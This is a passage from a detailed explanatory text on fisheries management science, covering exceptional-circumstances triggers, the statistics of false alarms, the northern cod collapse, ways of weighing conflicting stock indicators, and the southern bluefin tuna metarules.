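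Parts of this check were weaker than the result suggests. Scientists had replaced the CPUE series in 2022 because of technical problems, so the check compared a new series with predictions made for the old one. For genetic data that identify related fish, Takahashi and Itoh could not retrieve the 2019 simulations and used a model from the 2023 stock assessment instead. A model refitted to recent data is more likely to agree with new data, which makes the test easier to pass. A committee can avoid both problems by archiving the simulated data when it adopts a procedure and recalculating the intervals when it replaces an index.

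### Criteria in written protocols

NAFO's early experience shows that a protocol has to name its data sources as well as its limits. NAFO's *Recommendation from the FC Working Group on Greenland Halibut Management Strategy Evaluation* (2011) made catches and survey results the primary indicators, because scientists can compare them directly with simulated data. Quantities that depend on a further model, such as fishing mortality, were secondary. In the first comparison, the scientists' own estimate of the 2010 catch was above the simulated range, but the figure from NAFO's official statistics was within the range for one of the two model families, so whether circumstances were exceptional depended partly on which catch figure the committee accepted.

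By 2019 NAFO had a more exact list, which the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) circulated to its own members as an example. According to ICCAT's *NAFO Exceptional Circumstances Protocol* (2019), any of three things is enough:

- Survey results are missing. For the three surveys with a high weight in the rule, the limit is one missing value in five years. For the two with a low weight, it is two.
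- The composite index, which combines the surveys for use in the rule, falls outside the 90% interval from the main operating models.
- The commission has set a TAC that the procedure did not generate.

Weighting the surveys makes sense because a gap in an important one changes the rule's output more. The criterion about TACs also applies to overrides. The procedure sets every TAC in the simulations, so a commission that overrides it departs from the tested conditions. Under this protocol, an override is therefore grounds for examining whether the rule is still suitable the next time.

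NAFO leaves other evidence to expert judgement. Scientists compare each of the five surveys with its 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, compare the number of four-year-old fish with its long-term average, and check whether the actual catch differs from the total allowable catch. The simulations included catches 10% above it, which gives the experts a reference point for judging any difference.

The European Union proposed a stricter set of tests for North Atlantic albacore, a species of tuna, in a draft submitted to ICCAT (2021). The albacore procedure uses five series of catch per unit effort. Scientists would compare the updated series with the simulated ones every year, and a single year outside the 95% interval would count as exceptional circumstances. The scientists would then have to investigate, but the total allowable catch would not be cancelled automatically.

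The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) chose a looser approach for the South Pacific stock of the same species. Its *Conservation and Management Measure on a Management Procedure for South Pacific Albacore* (2025) gives examples of exceptional circumstances but expressly offers no firm definition of every case. The commission's scientists make a routine check each year and a detailed one every three years, alongside the stock assessment.

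| | Greenland halibut | North Atlantic albacore (draft) | South Pacific albacore (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data outside the range | Composite survey index outside the 90% interval | CPUE, biomass or fishing mortality outside the 95% interval in any year | Biomass estimates "substantially" outside the range; persistently few young fish |
| Missing data | More than one or two survey values in five years, depending on the survey's weight | Two or more CPUE series not updated for two or more years; catch data unavailable or substantially unreported | Important data missing, so that nobody can run the procedure |
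| Catches | TAC not generated by the procedure | Catch more than 20% above the procedure's TAC | Catch and fishing effort outside "an acceptable range" |
| New biological knowledge | Not on the list | Growth, maturity or natural mortality substantially different from the models | New knowledge with an appreciable effect on the models |

The 20% limit for North Atlantic albacore comes from simulations in which modellers tested the procedure with catches up to 20% above the TAC. The limit on missing CPUE series was less settled, and the draft included a request for the scientists to evaluate how many series the procedure needs. A committee should know which of its limits come from simulations and which are provisional guesses.

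Southern bluefin tuna scientists also "raise flags", which are informal warnings short of a declaration. One flag concerned tissue samples from adult fish, which were very scarce for three seasons because of disruption in Indonesia. The procedure could still calculate a total allowable catch, but the 2019 simulations had assumed the sampling would go ahead as planned. Takahashi and Itoh lowered this flag in 2025, when sampling had largely recovered, and raised another because the Indonesian fleet had started to fish more in a different area.

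### False alarms and missed changes

Even if the operating models are exactly right, an indicator will fall outside an interval that contains 95% of simulated results in one year out of 20, on average. With n independent indicators, the chance that at least one falls outside its interval in a given year is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 23% for five indicators and 40% for ten. Over six years, a committee that checks five indicators has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm.

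The same intervals often miss real changes. Suppose an indicator's simulated results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25% of the expected value, and the true stock is a quarter smaller than the models predict. The indicator's average has shifted by one standard deviation, but the indicator will fall outside the 95% interval in only 17% of years.

| Interval | False alarm, one indicator | False alarm, any of 5 | False alarm, any of 10 | One indicator catches a shift of 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations |
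|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 26% | 64% | 91% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 17% | 52% | 85% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 6% | 28% | 66% |

A committee with five indicators can bring its false alarm rate back to 5% by using 99% intervals, but each indicator then detects a one-standard-deviation shift in only 6% of years. Indicators are also seldom independent. For example, CPUE series from fleets that fish the same waters tend to rise and fall together, so the true false alarm rate for five indicators with 95% intervals is between 5% and 23%.

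Combining the indicators avoids much of this trade-off. If all five shift by one standard deviation, checking them separately catches the change in 61% of years, with false alarms in 23%. Checking their average against its own 95% interval catches it just as often, with false alarms in only 5%, because independent errors partly cancel. But an average can hide a change in one indicator. If only one of the five shifts, the average catches it in 7% of years.

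The 2012 version of NAFO's protocol checked three surveys and the catch separately against 90% intervals. If the four were independent, at least one would fall outside its interval by chance in about 34% of years, compared with 10% for the composite index. This is a good argument for the later protocol, in which the composite index has a fixed limit and experts examine the individual surveys.

Combining several years works in a similar way. If a single indicator has shifted by one standard deviation, it has a 53% chance of falling outside its 95% interval at least once in four years, compared with 19% if it hasn't shifted. The average of the four results detects the same shift 52% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of only 5%. Requiring two breaches in a row is cruder. It nearly eliminates false alarms, but has only a 27% chance of detecting a shift of two standard deviations in any given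 pair of years.

The committee has to wait for the data to get these gains. NAFO's working group judged that its scientists would need at least four years to see trends in the secondary indicators. Natural swings in a stock can also last for years, and four results then contain less independent information than the calculation assumes.

Carruthers (2021), in *Designing and Testing a Multi-Stock Spatial Management Procedure for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, used a simulation to measure the benefit of using several years of data. He looked for a trigger, based on a Gulf of Mexico survey index, that would detect a depleted western stock. One version used the yearly index and the share of western fish then in the western Atlantic. The other used a smoothed index and its slope over six years. In the table below, the target is the biomass that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

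| True size of the simulated stock | Triggered by the yearly index | Triggered by the smoothed index and slope |
|---|---|---|
| Above the target | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| Half the target to the target | 29.3% | 23.3% |
| A quarter to half the target | 72.8% | 94.3% |
| Below a quarter of the target | 99.6% | 100% |

The smoothed version raised fewer alarms for healthy stocks and missed fewer depleted ones. As with overrides, however, a larger share of alarms are false when the real problem is rare. In these simulations, the stock was below half the target about a quarter of the time, and about three quarters of the smoothed version's alarms were correct. If a real stock were that depleted only 5% of the time, about one alarm in three would be correct at the same error rates.

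Carruthers drew these simulations from the reference set, so they show how well the trigger detects a low stock under conditions the models already include. Detecting that the models are wrong is harder. Carruthers and Hordyk studied that problem in *Using management strategy evaluation to establish indicators of changing fisheries* (2019). Its abstract appears in *MSE Case Studies and Literature* (2023), a reading list from the US South Atlantic Fishery Management Council.

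One study examined five fisheries in which stock assessments had estimated a real change in the supply of young fish, natural deaths, growth, fishing efficiency or the sizes of fish caught. To evaluate a test for such changes, modellers simulate the fishery twice under the same procedure, once with the original operating model and once with the change. They then measure the test's *power*, or how often it detects the change when there is one.

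Carruthers and Hordyk's indicator considers several kinds of data together. Carruthers, in *Calculate mahalanobis distance (null and alternative MSEs) and statistical power*, documents software for the method, which by default uses the trend, variability and average of catches, the trend in an abundance index and the trend in the average length of fish. The software calculates how far a set of results lies from the centre of the simulated results, allowing for how the quantities normally vary together. For two indicators that lie a and b standard deviations from their expected values and have a correlation of ρ, the squared distance is

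D² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²).

D² measures how far the survey and catch per unit effort (CPUE), taken together, are from their expected values, allowing for the correlation between them. If both indicators follow bell curves and the models are right, D² exceeds 6 only 5% of the time. Suppose their correlation is 0.8. If both are 1.5 standard deviations below expectation, D² is 2.5, which is unremarkable. If the survey is 1.5 below and CPUE is 1.5 above, D² is 22.5. Each indicator is inside its own 95% interval, but the simulations almost never produce that combination. A conflict between indicators can therefore be evidence that conditions are outside the tested range, though it doesn't show which indicator is misleading.

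Carruthers and Hordyk found that the method's power to detect a change could be high even over short periods, but that it depended on the kind of change, the quality of the data and, strongly, the management approach. The management approach probably matters partly because a rule alters the data it responds to. If the rule cuts the catch whenever the survey falls, the survey may stay close to its expected value while the catch drifts away from what the models predict. A trigger that works under one procedure may therefore miss the same change under another. Carruthers and Hordyk recommend testing the criteria for exceptional circumstances in simulation before relying on them, as scientists already do for the procedure.

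### Choosing the trigger

The right width for an interval depends on what a breach triggers. If scientists only have to take a closer look, a false alarm wastes some of their time, and a 90% interval is acceptable. If a breach changes the catch, false alarms do more harm, and the committee needs a wider interval or further evidence. The limits need not be symmetrical. A committee worried mainly about a shrinking stock could put the whole 5% of false alarms at the lower end, which raises the chance of detecting a drop of one standard deviation from 17% to 26%.

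A committee could start a review when either one year's result falls outside the 99% interval or a four-year average falls outside the 95% interval. The single-year test would pick up large, sudden changes, and the average would pick up smaller ones that last.

Widening the set of operating models is another way to reduce breaches. Some sets used in South Africa appear to have been too narrow. *Learning from three decades of Management Strategy Evaluation in South Africa* (De Moor and colleagues, 2022) reports several departures from the procedures' catch limits in the previous ten years, after stocks had moved outside the range of the tested scenarios. But adding more and more extreme models widens the intervals until hardly anything falls outside them. The procedure must also perform acceptably in the added models, which may require lower catches every year.

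A list of numerical triggers covers only the problems its designers foresaw. If engine trouble keeps a survey vessel away from the main fishing grounds, every index might still fall inside its interval. An open-ended clause allows for such cases, but words like "substantial" and "persistent" let members claim an exception in any year when they dislike the TAC. WCPFC tries to prevent this by ruling out regular small adjustments and requiring a demonstration, through an agreed process, that the procedure is highly risky or inappropriate.

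The best arrangement is probably a short list of numerical triggers that start a review automatically, plus an open-ended clause with a heavier burden of proof. A member who invokes the clause should have to identify an event as clear-cut as Meehl's broken leg and estimate its effect on the catch.

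## Reading indicators that disagree

A falling survey and a rising catch rate can together put a stock outside the tested range, even when each result is within its own interval. The committee has to find out why the two disagree before it can judge whether the rule's response is too severe or too mild.

### Five causes and their checks

| Cause of the conflict | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The survey net happens to miss several large schools | Divide the gap between the indicators by its standard error; a ratio below about 2 is compatible with noise |
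| Different fish | The survey counts young fish and the fleet catches old ones | Recalculate both indicators for the same ages, areas and season |
| Time lag | Few fish are born this year, so few adults will be alive in six years | Shift the earlier indicator forward by the lag and compare again |
| Changed measuring process | Boats install better fish-finding equipment | Find the date of the change, then recalculate the indicator without the affected years or areas |
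| Real change in the system | Warmer water kills more fish | Look for the same change in independent indicators that have different weaknesses |

The quickest check is for noise. Suppose indicator A shows a 30% decline in the stock and indicator B a 10% rise, each with a standard error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the 40-point gap has a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1 points. The gap is 2.8 times its standard error, and noise alone would produce one at least that large in about one comparison in 200. More comparisons mean more false alarms here too. Ten indicators make 45 pairs, and about two of those will differ by more than two standard errors by chance.

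The check for a real change comes last because people can invent a biological explanation for almost any pair of numbers. A disagreement can also have two causes at once. If warm water drives fish out of the survey area, their distribution has changed and the survey also measures a smaller share of the stock. The committee should then rely more on whichever indicator still covers the whole stock.

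### Why catch rates can stay high as fish decline

Scientists who treat CPUE as an indicator of abundance usually assume that

CPUE = q × N,

where N is the size of the stock and q, the *catchability*, is the share of the stock that one unit of fishing effort catches. If q is constant, CPUE halves when the stock halves. But q often rises as crews gain experience and buy better equipment. If it grows by 5% a year, it will be 63% higher after ten years. A stock that has lost 35% of its fish by then will produce a CPUE 6% higher than at the start.

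Catchability can also rise because fish gather in dense groups and skippers go where the fish are densest. Suppose a stock fills ten fishing grounds and then shrinks to five, with the density on those five unchanged. Half the fish are gone, yet a boat on the remaining grounds catches as much per hour as before. Fisheries scientists call this *hyperstability*. They can allow for it by modelling CPUE as proportional to N^β, with β below 1. If β is 0.5, the stock must lose 75% of its fish before CPUE falls by half.

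### The northern cod collapse

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. In the century before 1950, the catch averaged about 250,000 tons a year. European trawlers helped push it to 800,000 tons in 1968, after which the stock collapsed for the first time. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977 and planned to rebuild the stock by letting fleets take only about 20% of the exploitable biomass each year. By the late 1980s the plan was in doubt, and the fisheries minister appointed a panel to review it. Harris (1990), *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, presents the panel's findings.

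Government scientists estimated the stock from past catches. For the fish born in a given year, they added up what fleets had since caught and allowed for natural deaths. This works well for fish born long ago, but it cannot count those still in the sea. To estimate those, the scientists needed to know what share of the stock fishing removes each year, and the estimate depends heavily on that share. In Harris's example, a catch of 150,000 tonnes implies a stock of 600,000 tonnes if fishing removes 25% of it, but 1 million tonnes if fishing removes 15%. The scientists estimated the share by fitting their calculations to two indicators, the CPUE of offshore trawlers and an autumn research survey.

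Both indicators misled the scientists. The CPUE series had come from foreign vessels until Canadian ones replaced them, and data from the two fleets overlapped only in 1978 and 1979. The Canadian fleet's efficiency rose sharply between 1980 and 1985, and while the series was still short, the scientists mistook the effect on CPUE for growth in the stock. The measure of effort may have added to the error because it counted only the hours when a trawl was on the bottom, so time spent searching for fish did not lower the CPUE. The unusually high 1986 survey result was also an artefact, probably of a change in the survey's timing.

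The stock grew until about 1984 because there were many young fish, and this growth made the errors harder to notice. In late 1988 the scientists had two more years of data and a new method that compared the survey with their estimates age by age. They concluded that fishing had been killing cod at no less than twice the planned rate since 1977.

Harris includes a check for changing efficiency that other committees could copy. Analysts estimated the 1988 fishing mortality of older cod from CPUE alone, then repeated the calculation with the early years left out. The estimate was 0.34 with the full series from 1978, 0.43 starting from 1981, and 0.57 starting from 1985, although the last two or three years alone gave 0.45. If natural deaths are ignored, fishing kills about 29% of the fish in a year at a mortality of 0.34 and about 43% at 0.57. The starting year should have made much less difference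 if the fleet's efficiency had been constant.

The panel judged that CPUE, the survey and the estimated biomass had all been roughly level since 1984, but CPUE and the survey conflicted on how hard the fleets were fishing. The full CPUE series implied a lower fishing mortality than the official estimate of about 0.44. The survey implied a higher one, in which case the stock had probably been shrinking for years. The scientists fitted to both and arrived at a figure in between.

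Level biomass also hid a shortage of younger cod, because six- and seven-year-olds were plentiful and their weight made up the difference. Fish aged five or less fell from 39% of the catch in 1984 to 25% in 1988. A committee that checked the number of three-year-olds as well as total weight would have known that the seemingly stable stock was heading for trouble.

Inshore fishermen had openly doubted the official view of the stock. The panel thought their doubts might have served as a warning if the scientists had been less committed to the belief that the plan was working. Even so, in February 1990 the panel saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival. It recommended cutting fishing mortality from 0.45 or more to 0.30 at once and to 0.20 as soon as feasible. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, after the stock collapsed again.

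*Northern Cod*, from the American ocean research programme U.S. GLOBEC, notes that many people believed the cod stock had collapsed in the mid to late 1980s because the official estimates fell so far between 1987 and 1989. Much of that drop came from scientists re-evaluating the survey and losing confidence in CPUE. When an estimate plunges, a committee should therefore ask how much of the change comes from new fish data and how much from a new reading of old data.

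Scientists disagree about how much the misread catch rates contributed to the collapse. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, describe two ways assessment errors lead to overfishing. Optimistic assessments directly raise the total allowable catch, and optimistic long-term forecasts encourage people to build too many boats. The second effect is harder to undo because the boats are still there after scientists correct the forecast.

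A later study, *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, re-estimated the historical population from the survey alone. It found that catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but found no evidence that the relationship scientists had assumed between catch rates and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. The case is therefore good evidence that catch rates can mislead an assessment, but it gives less support to the idea that handling them better would have saved the stock.

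The other possible explanation was a real change in the system. Some people blamed the collapse of Canadian cod on a shortage of young fish. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman compared six collapsed populations in *Why do fish stocks collapse?* and could not detect a drop in the numbers of young fish that should have contributed most to the spawning stock. They calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall reduction of 20%. This is evidence against a general failure of reproduction, but it does not rule out a decline in one population, and the Harris panel did see one in northern cod.

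The panel wanted more independent evidence, including acoustic surveys. According to *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) by DFO, Canada's fisheries department, the assessment model now uses tagging results and an acoustic survey of capelin, a small fish that cod eat. Neither depends on how well cod trawlers find fish.

### Unfished squares in the tuna index

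CPUE can also become unreliable when boats stop visiting part of a stock's range. For southern bluefin tuna, scientists divide the ocean and the season into cells and use a statistical model to estimate the catch rate in each. They combine the estimates into one yearly index, so that the index does not rise merely because boats move to better grounds. The main data come from Japanese longliners, which have fished in fewer and fewer cells since about 1990, so the model has to supply a value for the empty ones.

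Suppose the fleet fishes four of ten equal squares, with an average catch rate of 5. The average for the whole area is 2 if the other six squares hold no fish, 5 if they are just like the fished squares, and 8 if the model predicts a rate of 10 there. The catches are compatible with all three averages, so choosing between them depends on assumptions about the squares where nobody fished.

This problem produced a very high index value for 2018, which scientists noticed in 2019. *Meta-rules* (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2020) reports that the model had predicted very high catch rates in several unfished squares, and that the peak disappeared when scientists used other methods. Simulations that left out the 2018 value showed no catastrophic results for the stock or the catch. An interim index without the peak would have given a slightly larger TAC, so the faulty value was not inflating the catch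 that year. Recalculating the decision showed the committee whether the fault mattered, which it could not have learned just from finding the fault.

A new statistical model, adopted in 2022, removed the 2018 peak, but doubts soon returned because it predicted high catch rates in unfished squares for 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the 2024 index was the highest since the series began in 1969. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, also found that four-year-old fish, the youngest in the index, had a strong effect on recent values. These fish may have been unusually numerous, or crews may have kept more small fish as their quotas grew. Comparing the index with a version that starts at age five shows how much the four-year-olds affect it, but not which explanation is right. Records of the fish that crews release would help distinguish the two.

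Other evidence supports a growing stock. Genetic counts of related fish match the operating models' predictions, and tagging suggests that the number of two-year-olds is rising. But a separate trolling index of juveniles has been lower since 2017 than in the previous decade. A time lag cannot explain the conflict with the CPUE index, because fish that were juveniles in 2017 were old enough to enter that index by 2021 at the latest. The trolling lines may be missing young fish, or the CPUE index may be too high. It is therefore clearer that the stock is growing than how much it has recovered. This matters because CPUE was the main reason the procedure recommended a larger catch for 2027 to 2029.

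Better statistical methods cannot fully replace observations from the empty squares, but data from other fleets could fill some of them. The southern bluefin tuna commission's (CCSBT) *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) says that scientists have explored using Australian, New Zealand and Korean records. Some members find it difficult to grant access because the work requires such detailed data.

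### Averaging against rival hypotheses

If the committee cannot tell from the checks which indicator is wrong, it still has to act. In the earlier example, indicator A fell by 30%, indicator B rose by 10%, and each had a standard error of 10 points. Suppose the stock is in danger if it has declined by more than 20%.

Averaging the two indicators gives a decline of 10%. If they measure the same thing and their errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 10/√2, or 7.1 percentage points. A 20% decline is then 1.41 standard errors from the average, and the chance of a larger decline is 8%.

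The committee could instead treat the two indicators as rival hypotheses, one of which is right. If A is right, the chance that the decline exceeds 20% is 84%. If B is right, it is about 0.1%. With equal weights the chance is

0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 42%.

Both methods imply an average decline of 10%. They would lead to the same catch if the harm from a wrong catch grew with the square of the error, but they lead to different decisions when a large decline does disproportionate harm. Suppose failing to cut the catch after a decline of more than 20% would be five times as harmful as a needless cut. Cutting is then better whenever the chance of such a decline is above one in six. The committee would cut the catch if it treated the indicators as rival hypotheses and leave it alone if it averaged them.

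Noise is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between A and B, so the data cast doubt on the assumption behind the averaging method. Schnute and Hilborn (1993), in *Analysis of Contradictory Data Sources in Fish Stock Assessment*, developed a method that allows for the possibility that a model or dataset is wrong. Conventional methods take a weighted average of contradictory data and usually produce an answer in between. When Schnute and Hilborn allowed for such errors, the uncertainty grew and the most likely values lay at one of the extremes. Their example used contradictory trends in catch per unit effort for northern cod between 1978 and 1988.

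A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each indicator independently has a 20% chance of being misleading, in which case its reading could fall anywhere in a range of 100 points. Before seeing data, the committee would put the chance that both are sound at 64%. After seeing readings of −30 and +10, it should lower that to about 8%, and raise the chance that exactly one is misleading from 32% to 81%. A decline of 10% is then a poor guess, because both indicators would have to be off by two standard errors in opposite directions.

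Averaging is still the better method when the gap is small. If A showed a 12% decline and B an 8% decline, nothing would suggest that either was faulty, and ignoring one would waste information.

### Four ways to combine indicators

| Method | Result in the example | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 8% chance of a decline above 20% | Assumes that every indicator is sound |
| Rival hypotheses | 42% chance | Depends on weights that the data may not settle |
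| Traffic lights | One red light and one green | Discards the size of the change |
| Acting on the worst indicator | 84% chance | Becomes more pessimistic with each added indicator |

Modern stock assessments often combine indicators in one large model, which is close to averaging them. Maunder and Punt (2013) describe this approach, called integrated analysis. Scientists fit all the data together using a joint likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under each possible state of the stock. The method uses the data efficiently and carries uncertainty through to the result. But if one dataset is misleading, its error can spread to the whole assessment and leave the committee with a confident estimate that no dataset supports.

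Scientists can avoid this by fitting separate models, each relying on a different dataset, and calculating the outcome of every catch option under each model. Punt and Hilborn, in *Fisheries stock assessment and decision analysis*, describe this kind of analysis, including ways to weight the hypotheses using expert opinion or data from other stocks. The two families of Greenland halibut models were competing hypotheses of this kind. Choosing the weights is difficult, and the results depend on them. In the example, lowering the weight on A from 50% to 25% halves the chance of a dangerous decline, from 42% to 21%.

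The traffic light method suits fisheries with too little data for such models. The fisheries scientist John Caddy proposed it in the late 1990s. According to FAO's *A Brief Outline of the Traffic Light Method*, it was originally meant for cases such as shrimp, whose ages scientists could not determine. Each indicator gets a green, yellow or red light, and an agreed rule tightens fishing restrictions as the share of red lights grows. In *Use of the Traffic Light Method in Fishery Management Planning*, Halliday, Fanning and Mohn (2001) count it as an advantage that the method can include fishermen's experience, gathered through structured interviews. This would have given the doubts of Newfoundland's inshore fishermen a formal place in the assessment.

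The colours discard information, however. In early trials on Canadian stocks, scientists often drew the line between yellow and red at 60% of an indicator's long-term average. An index at 61% would then be yellow and one at 59% red, though the difference is meaningless. An index at 10% would also be red, the same as one at 59%. Halliday and colleagues favour a version in which values near a boundary count as partly one colour and partly the next. This makes the change between colours more gradual but still loses some detail.

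Counting lights also gives extra weight to indicators that share a source. If scientists use CPUE to calculate a biomass estimate and then give each its own light, a rise in the fleet's efficiency can turn both green. Grouping the lights by question, such as how large the stock is and how fast it is renewing itself, limits this problem. Halliday and colleagues warn that arguments over exact weights can be long and technical but add little accuracy, and they suggest focusing on which indicators to include. This advice is sensible when the indicators broadly agree, but when they split evenly the weights decide the outcome, and a committee that avoids the argument accepts equal weights by default.

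Acting on the worst indicator makes false alarms more likely as a committee adds indicators. Suppose the stock has not changed and every indicator is unbiased, with independent errors and a standard error of 10 points. On average, the worst of two indicators will show a decline of about 6%, the worst of five about 12% and the worst of ten about 15%. Members who dislike cuts would therefore have a reason to oppose new surveys. The method also gives no protection when all the indicators err in the same direction, as both cod indicators did in 1986. It is easiest to defend when there are only two or three indicators, the worst one has passed the checks for a measuring fault, and a missed decline would do lasting damage.

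When the checks don't resolve a conflict, rival hypotheses are usually the best of the four, provided the committee agrees on the weights before anyone calculates the catch they imply. If members can see the catch while they choose the weights, they will bargain over the weights as the whaling countries' scientists once argued over the estimates. In the example, a member who wants to avoid a cut needs only to argue that A has a 9% chance of being right, which brings the danger back down to the 8% that averaging gave.

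## Declaring an exception and choosing the response

After weighing its conflicting indicators, a committee must still decide whether conditions are exceptional and whether to change the catch. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) keeps these decisions separate. Its scientists have declared exceptions several times and still recommended the total allowable catch (TAC) that the rule produced.

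### Evidence, severity and urgency

The commission adopted its current management procedure, the Cape Town Procedure, in 2019. The procedure calculates the TAC from the CPUE of Japanese longliners, genetic counts of related fish, which indicate the number of adults, and a tagging programme that estimates the number of two-year-olds. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* gives its scientific committee three questions to answer in order:

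1. Is there evidence of exceptional circumstances? Every year the scientists consider whether anything has affected the procedure's data, whether the stock may be behaving very differently from the operating models, whether fishing has changed substantially and whether catches have exceeded the TAC.
2. How severe are the circumstances? The scientists consider how far conditions lie outside the tested range and, where possible, how this affects the procedure's performance. They must do this in the same year.
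3. Must the TAC change now? If not, the rule's TAC stands and the scientists may recommend other measures. If so, they advise a different one.

The commission of governments then makes the final decision. Only evidence that the scientific committee has reviewed can support an exception, so a government should not be able to claim one by presenting a new analysis at the commission's meeting.

Parts of the first question have numerical answers. The simulations assumed that fleets would stay within the TAC, and Takahashi and Itoh found that reported catches were below it in every year from 2017 to 2024. The simulations also allowed for unreported catches by countries outside the commission, equal to about 1,063 tonnes in 2024. Average estimates of these catches for 2007 to 2020 ranged from 223 to 632 tonnes. Neither comparison suggested an exception, but the estimates in the second stop in 2020,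 and fishing effort by those countries seemed to be rising.

Choosing the response separately makes it easier for members to judge honestly whether there is an exception. If every declaration changed the catch, members with fleets to protect would have a reason to dispute each one. Under the metarules, they can agree that something is wrong before they know whether it will affect their quotas.

### From more data to a new catch

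The metarules describe several responses short of a new TAC, and the commission has used most of them.

| Response | When it is suitable | Southern bluefin tuna example |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse existing data further or collect more | The reading may be noise, or the rule can cope with it | Very low aerial survey result, 2012 |
| Repair or restore a data source | The fault lies in the monitoring | New CPUE model, 2022; call to restore tagging, 2025 |
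| Test the procedure under the new conditions | The change may last | Planned in 2025 in case tagging was not restored |
| Replace the procedure | The old one can no longer run as tested | Cape Town Procedure, adopted in 2019 |
| Change the TAC at once | Waiting for the other responses would be dangerous | No example in the metarules |

In 2012 the commission was using an earlier procedure that relied partly on an aerial survey of young tuna. That year's survey result was very low, on the border of the simulated range. The scientists examined other evidence about young fish, but they left the TAC alone mainly because the procedure had performed well in simulations with few young fish. They recommended more analysis of environmental and fishery data for the next meeting. Their reasoning was sound because they considered what would happen if young fish really were scarce. The procedure could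 respond to a shortage by itself, so the committee did not need to respond first.

The end of the aerial survey required a stronger response. When the commission decided to cancel it in 2015, scientists simulated management without any index of young fish. They found that the stock would probably take longer to rebuild and that average catches would be lower. *Impacts of changes to the gene-tagging program* (Preece, Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes how this work led to a new tagging programme and then to the Cape Town Procedure.

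Replacing a procedure is too slow for an emergency because the metarules allow two to three years for it. The old procedure stays in use in the meantime unless exceptional circumstances apply. A committee that fears serious harm within that time has to change the TAC as well as order a review.

According to the metarules, the scientists also identified exceptions in other years, favourable and unfavourable, without recommending a change to the TAC set by the earlier procedure. CCSBT reports that a 2017 review of the survey, CPUE, unreported deaths, Indonesian catches and updated operating models found no reason to modify the TAC for 2018.

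This record could mean that the procedure handled every problem well, or that the committee finds it too hard to depart from the rule. CCSBT requires the scientific committee to make its recommendations by consensus, so one objecting delegation can block a change. The stock has grown since 2009, which is reassuring, but the committee has therefore not had to respond to a collapse under these rules, and its restraint so far is weak evidence of how quickly it would act in a crisis.

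### Limits on changing the catch

The metarules forbid using an exception for small adjustments to the TAC, or "tinkering". If the committee does decide that the TAC should change, two guidelines restrict its choice:

- If the risk is that the TAC is too high, the rule's output should be an upper bound, and the change should be at least x%.
- If the risk is that the TAC is too low, the rule's output could be a minimum, and the change should again be at least x%.

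Suppose the rule gives a TAC of 20,000 tonnes and x is 10. Scientists who fear overfishing can recommend 18,000 tonnes or less, or leave the TAC at 20,000. A TAC of 19,000 is too small a change. Like the fixed penalty for overriding a rule, the minimum stops the committee from reopening the decision over a small difference.

The upper bound also rules out 21,000 tonnes. The scientists carry out an urgent new assessment before they choose a different TAC, and that assessment could produce a higher number than the rule did. Without the bound, members could respond to a warning of overfishing by allowing a larger catch.

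Under the two guidelines, the rule's TAC "should be" an upper bound when overfishing is the risk, but only "could be" a minimum when the catch may be too low. The committee therefore has more freedom to recommend a cut despite some evidence that the stock is doing well than to recommend an increase despite some evidence of danger.

Both guidelines can apply at once when indicators conflict. If a survey suggests that 20,000 tonnes is too high and CPUE suggests that it is too low, the rule's TAC becomes both an upper bound and a minimum, so 20,000 tonnes is the only choice. The scientists have to decide which risk is more serious before they can recommend a different TAC. Favouring the rule's output is reasonable when the evidence is evenly balanced, but it can also keep a bad TAC in place if members can prolong the dispute.

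The weakest part of the guidelines is that x has no fixed value. The committee chooses it using projections from the urgent assessment, so that the size of the change reflects how severe the problem is. But by then members know which catches each value would allow. If the assessment points to 19,000 tonnes, those who want the cut can argue for an x of 5 and those who oppose it can argue for an x of 10. A commission could avoid this by agreeing on the minimum when it adopts the procedure and using the assessment only to set the size of any larger change.

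A committee can also write the emergency response into the procedure. *Initial Tristan island exceptional circumstances rule development* (2022) considers four ways to do this for the fishery at Tristan da Cunha in the South Atlantic. Each would allow the TAC to fall by more than 5% in a year if the recent average CPUE dropped below a set level, and the modellers tested all four against three bad scenarios. A committee making the larger cut would then be following its rule and would not have to negotiate a new percentage. But the trigger depends on CPUE, which can stay high while a stock shrinks. Such a trigger covers only a foreseen problem in a foreseen indicator, so the committee still needs a way to handle others.

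### The cut to gene-tagging

The exception that the tuna scientists declared in 2025 began with a budget decision. In 2024 the commission reduced funding for gene-tagging, the programme that had replaced the aerial survey, for the next two years. Scientists in this programme take tissue from about 5,000 live two-year-old tuna and release them. They later take samples from about 10,000 fish in the harvest and look for the same DNA. In simplified form, the estimated number of two-year-olds is

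N = 5,000 × 10,000 / m,

where m is the number of matches. With 25 matches, the estimate is 2 million fish. Its relative error is roughly 1/√m, or 20%. If there are really 3 million fish, the scientists should expect about 17 matches and an error of 24%. The designers based their sample sizes on a typical year class of 2 million fish and a maximum of 3 million, and aimed for an error of 25%, so the simple formula gives a good idea of why they needed so many samples.

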